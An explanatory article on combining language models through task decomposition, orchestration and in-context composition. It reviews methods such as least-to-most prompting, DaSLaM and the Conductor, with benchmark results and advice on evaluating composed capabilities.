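# Measuring what several AI models can do together: task decomposition across models and in-context composition

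## How several models solve one task

Task decomposition across models uses two or more language models to solve a single problem. One model splits the problem into smaller questions, and another, usually larger, model answers them. A short program then places the answers in a prompt with the original problem, and a model solves the problem from that prompt. Only text passes between the models, and their weights (the numbers learned in training) do not change, so a user needs only ordinary access to each model to combine them this way.

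Two models together sometimes solve problems that neither solves alone. In those cases, an evaluator who tests each model separately underestimates what a user with access to both can do.

### Having a capability and showing it

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, describe capability evaluations as tests of what AI systems can and cannot do. The word "can" needs a definition before anyone measures it, and *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers one. A model M has a capability if

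$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \ge \tau$$

where q is a question from a family Q of similar questions, p is a prompt from a family P of prompts, m is the score on that question under that prompt, and τ is a baseline that the average must clearly exceed. The result must also hold when the tester rewords the questions and prompts slightly. One lucky answer is therefore not a capability.

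A model's average score over prompts can depend heavily on which prompts are included. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. On the part of SCAN that tests long commands, the model got 16.2% right with a prompt that contained worked, step-by-step translations, and 99.7% right when a further prompt first had it split each command into short ones. The model's weights were the same both times, but an evaluator who had only the first prompt would have reported that the model cannot do the task.

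*The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability "latent" if prompting or directly adjusting the model's internal activity can bring it out, and "absent" if the model would need further training to acquire it. A low score is consistent with either. *Capability elicitation* is the search for the prompts, tools and arrangements that produce the best performance a model or system can reach. A low score is stronger evidence of inability when more effort went into this search, but it is never conclusive because there is always another prompt to try.

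The effort put into eliciting a model's performance can matter more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that on certain agentic tasks (tasks in which a model acts over many steps, often with tools), the elicitation method changed the results much more than the model version did. The models in that comparison are now old, and the ratio may have shifted. Whatever the ratio is now, *Frontier Lag*'s conclusion still holds that a claim about what a model can do describes only one test configuration if it omits how the performance was elicited.

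A single failure is even weaker evidence that an ability is missing. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists several causes of a wrong result that are unrelated to ability: an accident of generation, ambiguous wording, and an error in the software that extracts the answer. A high score can also mislead, because a model may have memorised the test items. If the evaluator can rule that out, a high score shows that at least one arrangement produces the right answers.

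The labels "latent" and "absent" describe the capabilities of one model, but two models together can have a capability that each lacks. *Composed capability* means what a combination of models can do under a stated arrangement and budget, since the result depends on both. In the framework of Carro and colleagues, evaluators identify the system (its name, its version, whether it is a fine-tuned variant) and its operating context (settings, tools, limits on tokens or queries). For a combination, this description has to cover every model, the prompts that pass between them and the total budget for all calls.

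### A worked problem

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, print a school word problem that is small enough to follow from start to finish. Mark, a copy-editor, edits 1,000 sentences a week, half of them for publisher A and half for publisher B. Publisher A pays 5 cents a sentence and publisher B pays twice as much. How much does Mark make in a week? The researchers had fine-tuned Vicuna, a model with 13 billion parameters, on subquestions from the larger GPT-3.5. The small model divides the problem into three subquestions:

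1. How many of Mark's weekly sentences are for publisher A?
2. How many sentences does he edit for publisher B?
3. What does publisher B pay per sentence?

The larger model has to supply the answers, which are 500, 500 and 10 cents. The last step is then 500 × 5 + 500 × 10 = 7,500 cents.

The *decomposer* model splits the task into subtasks, and a *solver* model answers each one. The *composer* model receives these answers in its prompt and produces the final answer. This last step is *in-context composition*, which means solving a task from partial answers or solved examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

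None of the three subquestions asks for publisher A's rate, because the problem already states it. A composer with only the numbers 500, 500 and 10 in its prompt could not solve the problem. A test that leaves the original problem out of the prompt will therefore produce failures that look like the fault of a weak composer.

The decomposer, solver and composer are roles, and one model may fill several of them. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a single prompt contains the problem and all the subquestions, with instructions to answer them in order and then solve the original problem. One model therefore acts as both solver and composer in the same call. Other set-ups send each subquestion separately and collect the answers.

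The split can also be wrong when every sub-question is answered correctly. Without the fine-tuning, the same small model generated sub-questions about what publishers A and B each pay for 1,000 sentences. The correct answers are 5,000 and 10,000 cents. A composer that adds them gets 15,000 cents, twice what Mark makes.

### Who writes the final answer

In Wu and colleagues' set-up, the strong solver composes the final answer. The decomposer can be a small model, because splitting a question mostly requires understanding its wording. In their example, a model can easily split the question of whether Messi or Ronaldo is older into finding two ages and comparing them, without knowing either age. The solver needs that knowledge and must also make use of the subquestions. Because it receives the whole task as well, a test of this set-up measures how much better the strong model does when another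 model has split the question first.

The weak model that divided the task can also combine the answers. The strong model then works on the subquestions and may never receive the original task. The weak model has to notice when an answer does not fit and do any remaining reasoning, which for Mark's wages is two multiplications and an addition. In a long proof, combining the answers may be the hardest part, and then a weak model can fail even when the answers are good. The subquestions also have to make sense on their own. A model that has no text about Mark cannot answer "How many sentences does he edit for publisher B?" A small model that calls larger ones as tools, like the 8-billion-parameter model in *ToolOrchestra* (2025), could work in this way if it writes the final answer itself.

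With more than two models, an *orchestrator* model often decides which models to call, what instructions to give them, and which earlier answers to show each one. The models it can call are its *worker pool*. The last worker called can be the composer. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) returns that worker's output as the final answer. In a coding task, one worker might devise an algorithm and a second write the program with the algorithm in its prompt. Such an orchestrator need not be able to solve or even check any part of the task. But if it plans all the calls in advance, it has to foresee which earlier answers the last worker will need, because that worker can't use an answer left out of its prompt.

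Every composer has to use correct answers to the preliminary steps and should withstand wrong ones. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, measures these two abilities separately. It compares success rates on a task when the prompt contains no answers to the preliminary steps, correct answers, or deliberately false ones. For Mark's wages, an evaluator would give the composer the problem alone, then with the correct answers 500, 500 and 10, and then with a wrong set such as 400, 500 and 10. A composer that succeeds only with the correct numbers depends on a solver that makes no mistakes. If a composer also succeeds on the problem alone, the task didn't need to be divided.

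### Routing, voting and merging

Other techniques also draw on several models. Evaluators should keep them apart from decomposition, because their limits differ.

In *routing*, software picks one model for each query and passes the whole query to it. In Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the base version of Fugu is a router, while the Ultra version composes workflows of several models. Even a router that always chose the best model would fail every question that no model in the pool can answer alone. In long tasks, a router may pick a different model at each turn. Each model then continues from what the earlier ones wrote, so this kind of routing is also a form of composition.

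*Voting* means asking several models the whole question, or asking one model several times, and taking the most common answer. The winning answer is always one that some model reached unaided, and if most of the models make the same mistake, that mistake wins the vote. Decomposition can produce an answer that no model reaches from the question alone. It is also more fragile, because one wrong subanswer can make the final answer wrong, whereas a vote can still be right despite one wrong answer.

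*Merging* combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them, into one new model. It requires access to the weights, and the models usually need compatible architectures. As Sakana AI points out, this largely limits merging to openly released models. Decomposition also works with models that a company offers only as an online service. Evaluators can test a merged model like any other, whereas decomposition produces no single model to test.

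### From one prompt to trained orchestrators

The method behind the SCAN result is *least-to-most prompting*. Dividing a question was not new in 2022, and Zhou and colleagues cite work from 2020 by Ethan Perez and others, in which trained models split a question into independent parts and combined the answers. Least-to-most prompting needs no training. One model receives a few examples of how to divide a problem, followed by the problem itself, and lists the subquestions. It then answers them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next, and answers the original question last. When the task was to join the last letters of twelve words, the method reached 74.0%, against 31.8% for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning without first dividing the problem. The gain was much smaller on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, where the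 method scored 62.39% against 60.87%. It was largest on problems of five or more steps (45.23% against 39.07%), and on two-step problems the method did slightly worse than chain-of-thought. Zhou and colleagues attributed the limit to how the model divided the problems, because almost every GSM8K problem it failed became solvable with a decomposition written by hand. They concede, however, that a person who can divide a problem correctly has more or less solved it. The examples also transferred poorly between subjects. A prompt showing how to divide mathematics problems did not help with a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

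If dividing the task is the bottleneck, a specialised model might do it better. In *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning* (2023), Juneja, Dutta and colleagues trained a separate decomposer to guide a much larger solver. A year later, Wu and colleagues introduced the fine-tuned model in the copy-editor example. In 2025, trained models also began to choose the workers. The orchestrator built by Nielsen and colleagues writes the subtasks and assigns them in plain language, whereas earlier routers picked from preset options. The orchestrator in *ToolOrchestra* learned through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to call stronger models. In 2026, Sakana AI publicly released its orchestrators, and *E³-Orch* (2026) again applied reinforcement learning to orchestration. These decomposers and orchestrators from 2023 to 2025 were all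 small, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and most directed far larger models.

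## Choosing which model divides the task

A weaker model can divide the task if the question is self-contained and a stronger model writes the final answer. Studies from 2023 and 2024 showed this for mathematics and question answering, mostly with small models that the researchers had trained to write subquestions. But later studies found that a weak planner limits the whole system on tasks that need web searches, files and changes of plan.

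### Learning from the solver's first attempt

Juneja and colleagues called their 2023 system DaSLaM. Its decomposer is a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, and its main solver is OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with 175 billion. It handles a question in four steps:

1. The solver attempts the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The decomposer receives the question and this attempt, and generates subquestions.
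3. The solver answers the subquestions one at a time, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next.
4. The original question goes at the end of this prompt, and the solver answers it again.

The solver is therefore also the composer. Its first attempt gives the decomposer evidence of what went wrong. In one algebra problem, the solver confused the value of a² with the value of a. The decomposer then wrote a subquestion about the value of a, and the solver got the problem right on its second attempt.

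Juneja and colleagues trained the decomposer, a small model, in two stages. They first had text-davinci-003 write subquestions for 7,000 questions, using reference solutions, and trained the decomposer to reproduce them. This taught it how to split a question but nothing about the solver's errors. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning: the decomposer generated subquestions, the solver worked through them, and the decomposer received a reward based on the result. Only the decomposer's weights changed, and even training needed just the solver's text output.

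A reward for the final answer alone would give the decomposer little guidance, so Juneja and colleagues added up five parts:

- **Coverage:** how many distinct nouns and numbers the subquestions contain, relative to the original question.
- **Consistency:** whether each answer gives the quantity that its subquestion asks for, and how similar the two texts are.
- **Order of operations:** how much of the reference solution's arithmetic the solver carries out in the same order.
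- **Closeness to the reference:** whether each step of the solver's reasoning resembles the reference solution more than the first attempt did, with a penalty if it does not.
- **Correctness:** one point if the final answer is right.

The consistency part can reward wrong answers. In Juneja and colleagues' example, a good worker paints a house in 12 hours, and the subquestion is how many good workers could paint it in 3 hours. The solver answers 3 when the correct answer is 4, yet the decomposer still earns 1.70 points, more than the 1 point for a correct final answer. Because consistency points add up across subquestions, a decomposer could in principle earn more from subquestions with relevant-looking answers than from helping the solver reach the right result.

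The training helped despite this flaw. Scores on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra word problems, show the effect of the training separately from that of simply dividing the problem.

| Arrangement, with text-davinci-003 as solver | AQuA score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompting | 41.6 |
| Solver divides its own problem (least-to-most prompting) | 44.7 |
| Large model, prompted to act as decomposer | 45.4 |
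| Trained 13-billion-parameter decomposer, without the solver's attempt | 53.2 |
| The same decomposer, with the solver's attempt | 54.5 |

The large prompted decomposer is the same model as the solver, so its 45.4% is close to what least-to-most prompting achieves. Replacing it with a trained model less than a tenth of its size added 7.8 points. Access to the solver's attempt added only 1.3 more.

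The attempt mattered much more on other tests. In number theory, it raised the score from 18.4% to 26.1%. Juneja and colleagues also used JEEBench, a set of harder problems from Indian engineering entrance exams that were not used in training. On its multiple-choice physics questions, the solver scored 33.33% with step-by-step prompting, 20.8% with subquestions written without the attempt, and 55.55% with subquestions written after it. On unfamiliar problems, then, subquestions from a decomposer that cannot see the attempt may make the solver less accurate.

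DaSLaM did not score highest in every subject. In calculus it scored 18.2%, against 18.8% for Demonstrate-Search-Predict, a method that combines a language model with text retrieval. In geometry it scored 21.4%, against 22.0% for the large prompted decomposer. These 0.6-point gaps are too small to show which method is better. But training a small model to divide problems doesn't always beat prompting a large one. Without the solver's attempt, the trained decomposer scored slightly lower than the large prompted one in algebra (31.6% against 32.1%) and about 3 points lower in geometry (19.04% against 22.0%).

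The solver also has to be good enough to use the subquestions. With a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA as solver, DaSLaM raised the AQuA score from 17.7% to 22.0%. AQuA questions have five options, so random guessing would score about 20%.

One of the published failures shows a poor division of a task. A train would cover its route in 10 hours at 100 miles an hour, but it slows to 75 after a quarter of the distance, and the task is to find how long the journey takes. One subquestion is about the train's speed, even though it travels at two speeds, and another repeats the original question. The solver correctly works out that the last 750 miles take 10 hours. It only had to add the 2.5 hours for the first quarter, but no subquestion covers the two times separately, and its final answer is wrong. DaSLaM's decomposer writes its subquestions without seeing the answers to earlier ones, so it could not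 adjust later ones in response.

### Teaching a small model to divide or to solve

An evaluator who can train only one small model must choose whether to teach it to divide problems or to solve them. Wu and colleagues tested both options using *distillation*, which trains a small model to reproduce a larger model's outputs. They trained one copy of Vicuna to reproduce GPT-3.5's subquestions, at most three per problem, as in the copy-editor example, and another copy to reproduce GPT-3.5's answers.

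Besides GSM8K, the experiments included DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage of text, and Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each combine two simpler ones. DROP scores measure overlap with the reference answer, while GSM8K and Bamboogle scores measure the percentage of correct answers.

| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3.5 | 20.32 | 46.51 | 49.6 |
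| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.13 | 55.73 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna, as released | GPT-3.5 | 62.93 | 47.13 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna, trained to divide | GPT-3.5 | 67.02 | 55.19 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, as released | 28.13 | 21.29 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to solve | 48.98 | 13.37 | 31.2 |

The trained decomposer came within 2.4 points of GPT-3.5 on every test and beat it on GSM8K. The trained solver fell short of GPT-3.5 by 16 points on GSM8K, 23 on Bamboogle and 42 on DROP, where it did worse than Vicuna without extra training. Wu and colleagues say this is because solving requires knowledge that a few demonstrations cannot give a small model. Their training method may have added to the problem, because the solver learned from texts that also contained answers to the subquestions, and it sometimes gave one of those as its final answer.

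The increase on GSM8K from 20.32% to 65.13% overstates the benefit of dividing problems, because GPT-3.5 had to answer directly in the single-stage test. In Zhou and colleagues' work, an older model had already scored about 61% with chain-of-thought prompting.

Wu and colleagues also report that the trained decomposer transfers well to new subjects. They tested a version of Vicuna trained only on subquestions that had led GPT-3.5 to the correct answer. After training on DROP, it scored 63.15% on GSM8K, close to the 65.13% with GPT-3.5 as decomposer but barely above the 62.93% with untrained Vicuna. Training on GSM8K raised the DROP score from 47.13 to 51.05, compared with 57.97 after training on DROP itself. An evaluator who borrows a trained decomposer should therefore compare it with the untrained model on the new task.

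The benefit of training also depended on the solver. With GPT-3.5 as solver, the trained decomposer beat the untrained one by 9.5 points on GSM8K and 14.6 on DROP. With GPT-4, the gains were only 3.0 and 1.6 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that weaker solvers benefit more, but Vicuna, the weakest solver, gained only 2.0 points on GSM8K. GPT-3.5, the middle solver, gained the most on that benchmark, perhaps because a weak solver can't answer even good subquestions and a strong one can cope with bad ones. If so, a small decomposer may add little to today's much stronger models on problems like these.

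Wu and colleagues estimated that the small decomposer cut the total cost by about 17% on GSM8K and 40% on DROP. The savings were moderate because the large model still solved the problems.

Training the small model to divide problems also made it worse at solving them. When Wu and colleagues used the trained decomposer as a solver, it scored 5.99% on GSM8K, compared with 28.35% for the untrained model given the same subquestions. A small model trained only to divide problems is therefore a poor choice for writing the final answer.

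### When planning is the hard part

On tasks with tools, planning seems to need the stronger model. In *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026) found that performance depended mainly on the planner's capacity and less on the size of the models it called. They tested Qwen3 models on several benchmarks, including GAIA, whose questions require a system to search the web, read files and calculate. They prompted the models for their roles but did not train them.

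The orchestrator sends short instructions to sub-agents, models that each do one narrow job such as web search or coding. It receives a brief summary of each result, decides what to do next and eventually writes the final answer. Bad planning can waste every later step. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator sent a question about a video to a tool that did not exist, and repeated the call until it ran out of turns. When it could write out its reasoning first, it found another source with a single call.

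When only the orchestrator did this reasoning, or "thinking", it roughly halved the number of turns and tool calls and added only 0.6 seconds per question on average. Thinking by the sub-agents added 6.1 seconds, because the orchestrator still called them about as often.

However, more thinking does not always help. In an earlier version of the study, one model played all the roles under different prompts. A 32-billion-parameter model with tools answered 25.45% of the 165 GAIA questions without thinking, but 20.61% when it thought in the planner role. Chance may explain part of this eight-question difference.

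The same version also reports that small models with tools can beat a much larger model without them. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 18.18% with tools, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 12.73% without them. Size still helped, since the larger model scored 25.45% with the same tools.

*PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for pairs of a planner and an executor, provides further evidence that the planner matters more than the executor. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, the pair scored about 30%, whether the executor was the same model or the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and Gemini 2.0 Flash as executor, it scored about 50%. These models, too, were only prompted.

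### Training or the type of task

Training is one possible reason that small decomposers worked for Juneja and colleagues and for Wu and colleagues, while planning on GAIA called for a more capable model. The most successful small decomposers were trained, and the GAIA orchestrators were not. The AQuA results support this explanation, because the trained 13-billion-parameter model beat a far larger prompted one. *ToolOrchestra* also showed that reinforcement learning can prepare a small model to direct stronger ones. Size may still matter after training, and Nielsen and colleagues compared trained orchestrators with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

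But a lack of training probably isn't the whole explanation, because untrained small decomposers often don't do badly on mathematics and simple questions. In Wu and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-3.5 with untrained Vicuna as decomposer lowered the score by only 2.2 points on GSM8K, though by 8.6 on DROP. On Bamboogle, untrained Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, did slightly better as decomposer than GPT-3.5 (56.8% against 54.4%, a difference of three questions).

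The type of task explains more. A school word problem contains all the facts, so a decomposer can write the whole list of subquestions at the start. Wu and colleagues found that doing so scored slightly higher on GSM8K than choosing each subquestion after seeing the previous answer (65.13% against 62.92%) and used less than half the tokens. On GAIA, the next useful search often depends on what the last one found, so a fixed list would often fail.

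An orchestrator on such tasks also does more than divide the work. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for models that manage other models, lists six operations, including choosing each sub-agent's tools, scheduling the work and integrating the results. An orchestrator can fail to integrate the results properly even if every sub-agent reports correctly.

A GAIA question shows the difference between dividing a task and managing it. The question is who was prime minister, in April 1977, of the first place named in the Book of Esther. It is easy to divide into finding the place and then finding its prime minister. With thinking turned off, the 32-billion-parameter model in Żywot and colleagues' study ran two searches and correctly answered Morarji Desai of India. With thinking turned on, it searched only for the place and then named a prime minister of Iran. A decomposer that wrote both subquestions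 and passed them to a solver could not have skipped the second one in this way.

The two groups of studies also differ in which model can correct a bad plan. In DaSLaM and in Wu and colleagues' system, the strong solver receives the original problem and can ignore an unhelpful subquestion. On GAIA, the orchestrator writes the final answer and the sub-agents receive only short instructions, so a stronger sub-agent cannot correct the plan. This difference may matter as much as the type of task, but none of these experiments varies it separately. A direct test would run the same small orchestrator on GAIA with and without training, and in each case have either the orchestrator or a stronger model write the final answer from the original question and the collected results.

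### A large planner with small workers

In *Self-Steering Language Models*, MIT researchers Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) chose the larger model to do the planning. In their system, DisCIPL, GPT-4o plans and copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, write the text. The tasks have strict rules, such as writing a sentence of exactly 18 words with "Glasgow" as the fourth word, "in" as the eighth and "and" as the eleventh.

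GPT-4o writes only a Python program, which controls how the small model, called the follower, generates the sentence. The program builds several candidate sentences in parallel, often one word at a time. When the rules require a particular word, the program inserts it and multiplies the candidate's score by the probability that the follower gives that word. For example, "Glasgow" is very unlikely after "The year begins", so inserting it there sharply lowers the candidate's score. The software then drops low-scoring candidates and continues with copies of the better ones. If the program crashes, GPT-4o receives the error message and tries again.

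The table gives the percentage of outputs that obeyed all the rules. The sentence and paragraph tasks come from COLLIE, a benchmark for writing under constraints. The puzzles include poems, budgets and travel plans. OpenAI's o1 model reasons at length before it answers.

| System | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 4 | 60 | 8 |
| GPT-4o alone | 24 | 87 | 25 |
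| GPT-4o as planner, Llama-3.2-1B as follower | 81 | 88 | 42 |
| o1 alone | 95 | 99 | 82 |

The combination did much better than either of its models alone on sentences and puzzles. Word-by-word control was essential for sentences. When the program let the follower write complete sentences and only checked them afterwards, 11% were valid. The planner limited performance on the puzzles, where its programs did noticeably worse than programs the researchers wrote.

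Following the rules made DisCIPL's sentences less fluent. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, gave them 5.71 out of 10 for coherence, against 7.66 for o1's and 9.08 for GPT-4o's, many of which broke the rules. MIT EECS's article about the work, *Enabling small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks*, describes the coherence as similar to o1's, which is generous given these scores. It also reports that DisCIPL cost 80.2% less than o1.

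The experiment does not show how much of the gain depends on using two models. Python does the counting, which GPT-4o does unreliably in text, so GPT-4o might also do well if it both wrote the program and acted as the follower. Grand and colleagues mention using one model for both roles as future work. This control, single-model decomposition, would separate the benefit of the program from that of the second model. The method also needs access to the follower's word probabilities, which some online services do not provide.

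Small worker models can make sense for other tasks if the planner gives them narrow jobs. The system in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the small model GPT-4o-mini for its subtasks, on the grounds that each is simple and clearly defined. The workers do not see the original task; they rely on the planner's instructions and earlier results.

### Making the choice

An evaluator can find out which role needs the stronger model by running a small pilot with a strong and a weak model in each role. Wu and colleagues report results for all four pairings on DROP. GPT-3.5 in both roles scored 55.73. The score fell to 47.13 with untrained Vicuna as decomposer, 21.29 with Vicuna as solver, and 20.90 with Vicuna in both roles. The weak decomposer lowered the score by about 9 points and the weak solver by about 34, so the strong model should be the solver on DROP. In *PEAR*,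 the planner made the larger difference, so the strong model should plan there.

For capability elicitation, at least one run should use the strongest model as both decomposer and solver. A small decomposer is most useful when the evaluator can train it but cannot train the strong model, which is common when a company offers the strong model only online. Most of DaSLaM's gain on AQuA came from training the decomposer. The training problems should resemble the test problems, and the decomposer should see the solver's first attempt if the budget allows the extra call. The strong model should receive the original task and write the final answer, so that it has a chance to correct for a poor division.

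If the plan has to change as results come in, the evaluator should start with the strong model as orchestrator and give searches and other narrow jobs to smaller models. The same arrangement suits tasks with rules that a program can enforce. If the subtasks need expert knowledge, smaller models will probably fail even with a good plan, and the evaluator should use strong models for the subtasks too.

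## Training a small model to direct larger ones

An orchestrator divides the task and chooses the workers, so it has to account for what each worker does well. In December 2025, Nielsen and colleagues published the Conductor, a model they trained to learn these strengths by trial and error. It has 7 billion parameters and directs much larger models, including GPT-5. The Conductor writes a plan, which ordinary software carries out, and never answers a question itself.

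### A plan in three lists

For each question, the Conductor reasons briefly and then writes three Python lists of equal length. One list holds the subtasks, one holds the number of the worker assigned to each subtask, and the third, the *access list*, specifies which earlier answers each worker sees. A plan can have up to five steps.

Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with a programming problem about subarrays, which are unbroken stretches of a list of numbers. A subarray is complete if it contains as many different numbers as the whole list. The list 1, 2, 1 has two different numbers, and three of its subarrays contain both: the first two entries, the last two, and the whole list. The task is to write a program that counts the complete subarrays of any list. The Conductor's plan has two steps:

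| Step | Worker | Subtask | Access list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 2 | Develop an efficient way to count complete subarrays | Empty |
| 2 | Model 0 | Write the previous worker's algorithm in Python | All |

The software sends the question and the first subtask to Model 2, which replies with an algorithm. The software then sends the second subtask to Model 0. Because the access list for this step is "all", the prompt also contains the first subtask and Model 2's reply, formatted as earlier messages in a conversation. Model 0 is the composer, and the program it writes is the final answer.

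An empty access list lets workers solve parts of a problem independently. In another example, Susan buys four $20 tickets at a 25% discount, Pam buys five at a 30% discount, and the question is how much more Pam pays. Two workers each calculate one person's cost without seeing the other's work, and a third sees both results and subtracts. The Conductor also has two workers attempt the same question separately, so that the second cannot copy a mistake from the first.

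In the main version, a worker sees either all the earlier steps or none of them. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version that can select individual steps for a worker to see, such as the first and the third. It averaged 71.4% on four benchmarks, against 72.4% for the simpler version, so finer control did not help an orchestrator of this size.

An evaluator who copies the design should check what each worker receives. According to the Conductor's instructions, the first worker gets the user's question, but for later workers the instructions mention only the subtask and the messages in the access list. In the ticket problem, the second subtask omits the ticket price, so its worker also needs the original question.

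The Conductor sometimes leaves the division of the task to a worker. In another plan for the subarray problem, it assigns Gemini 2.5 Pro to break the problem down and the next worker to follow that breakdown. If such a plan succeeds, the division should be credited to the stronger model.

### Learning from the final answer

The Conductor started as Qwen2.5-7B, an openly released model. Its pool had seven workers: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, and four weaker open models, two of which were Qwen3-32B with and without thinking. The Conductor received only numbered labels for the workers, such as "Model 0", so it could not rely on information in its training data about well-known models. It had to learn from its rewards which worker was good at what.

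The 960 training problems came from four sources: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), RLPR (general reasoning) and an early version of LiveCodeBench (programming problems). For each plan, the Conductor received one of three rewards:

- 0 if the software could not read the three lists
- 0.5 if it could read them but the final answer was wrong
- 1 if the final answer was right

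The training method was *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and the method compares each attempt with the others in its group. Attempts that did better than the group's average become more likely in future, and those that did worse become less likely. The size of the push is called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

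Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures their spread around the mean. Suppose the Conductor writes four plans for one question. Two lead to the right answer, one to a wrong answer, and one is unreadable. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.415.

| Plan | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
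| Right answer | 1 | +0.90 |
| Right answer | 1 | +0.90 |
| Readable, wrong answer | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Unreadable | 0 | −1.51 |

Training lowers the probability of the unreadable plan the most. Once every plan in a group is readable, the half point no longer matters, because rewards of 0.5 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0 and 1 would. If all four plans succeed or all four fail in the same way, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. The training problems therefore have to be hard enough for some plans to fail and easy enough for others to succeed. Nielsen and colleagues say the strong workers make this easier, since even a clumsy plan sometimes leads GPT-5 to the right answer.

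Training ran for 200 rounds on two graphics processors. Each round used four problems, so the run covered at most 800 of the 960 available. The Conductor wrote 64 plans per problem, or 51,200 in all. Training updated only the 7-billion-parameter Conductor, but the workers had to carry out every readable plan, so repeating the training means paying for many calls to commercial models.

The Conductor's prompt also contained four example plans. Without them, its score on newer LiveCodeBench problems fell from 64.3% to 54.9%. The examples worked best when they came from tasks unlike the training problems. When they came from the same benchmarks as the training problems, the score was 58.3%. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that a model can copy a plan for a similar task, whereas an unfamiliar example shows the model the format but leaves it to look for its own plan.

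Early in training, the Conductor wrote reasonable subtasks but rarely assigned one worker to check another's work. Later it used planners, checkers and second attempts. For LiveCodeBench, it came to use Gemini and Claude as planners and GPT-5 as the programmer, after workflows with GPT-5 as the planner had done much worse. It received no reward for making fewer calls, yet it used about three steps on average. It typically used one or two steps for factual MMLU questions and often used three or four for programming problems.

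The whole plan gets a single reward, so if the last worker makes a mistake, GRPO lowers the probability of every subtask in the plan, even an excellent first one. Sampling many attempts per question averages out some of this noise.

### Full and restricted budgets

Nielsen and colleagues tested the Conductor on three benchmarks it had not trained on. AIME25 has 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the hard part of BigCodeBench has 148 programming tasks that require many different library functions, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. The tests used a full budget, which let every model reason and write at length, and a restricted budget, which capped each call's output at 4,096 tokens. Under the restricted budget, the researchers also set reasoning to the minimum, which was 128 tokens for Gemini, none for Claude and the "minimal" setting for GPT-5.

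| Budget | System | AIME25 | BigCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Conductor | 93.3 | 37.9 | 87.5 | 72.9 |
| Full | GPT-5 | 90.8 | 32.8 | 82.3 | 68.6 |
| Full | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3 | 37.5 | 84.8 | 66.9 |
| Full | Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.3 | 37.2 | 77.7 | 63.1 |
| Restricted | Conductor | 66.7 | 37.8 | 81.3 | 61.9 |
| Restricted | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 35.1 | 75.3 | 52.3 |
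| Restricted | GPT-5 | 46.7 | 33.8 | 72.7 | 51.1 |
| Restricted | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.3 | 35.8 | 67.3 | 46.1 |

The Conductor outscores the best single worker by an average of about 4.3 points when the workers have full reasoning budgets, and by more than twice as much, about 9.6 points, when those budgets are restricted.

The main reason is that a workflow restores some of the reasoning that the restriction removes. A single model gets one short call, while the Conductor can use up to five, so that one worker plans, another solves and a third checks. With a full budget, a model such as GPT-5 can plan and check its own work before it answers, so separate calls for these steps add less. The effect is clearest on AIME25, where the full budget raised GPT-5's score from 46.7% to 90.8% and the Conductor's lead over it shrank from 20 points to 2.5, less than one problem. A model that scores 90.8%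 can also gain at most 9.2 points.

A *composition gain* is the combination's score minus the score of the best single model with the same budget. Neither figure quite qualifies, because in both settings the Conductor could make several calls where the single model made one. Nielsen and colleagues ran a closer comparison under restricted budgets, on the four benchmarks related to the training problems. With an output limit five times as long, Gemini's average rose from 64.1% to 67.6%, and the Conductor's lead over it fell from about 8 points to under 5, though Gemini's reasoning limit stayed at 128 tokens. Letting a model revise its own answer for five rounds helped little, and the best result was GPT-5's 64.5%. A comparison that let a single model use the whole workflow's token budget for reasoning would be more informative.

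On MMLU, the Conductor used about half as many tokens per question as a vote over five GPT-5 answers (735 against 1,376) and scored higher (93.1% against 91.3%). Nielsen and colleagues write that all but one of the competing multi-model methods cost more to run than the Conductor, but their own figures show a second exception. MASRouter, which picks models and team structures from preset options, cost 1.3 cents per question against the Conductor's 2.4, though it was much less accurate, at 56.9% against 72.4%.

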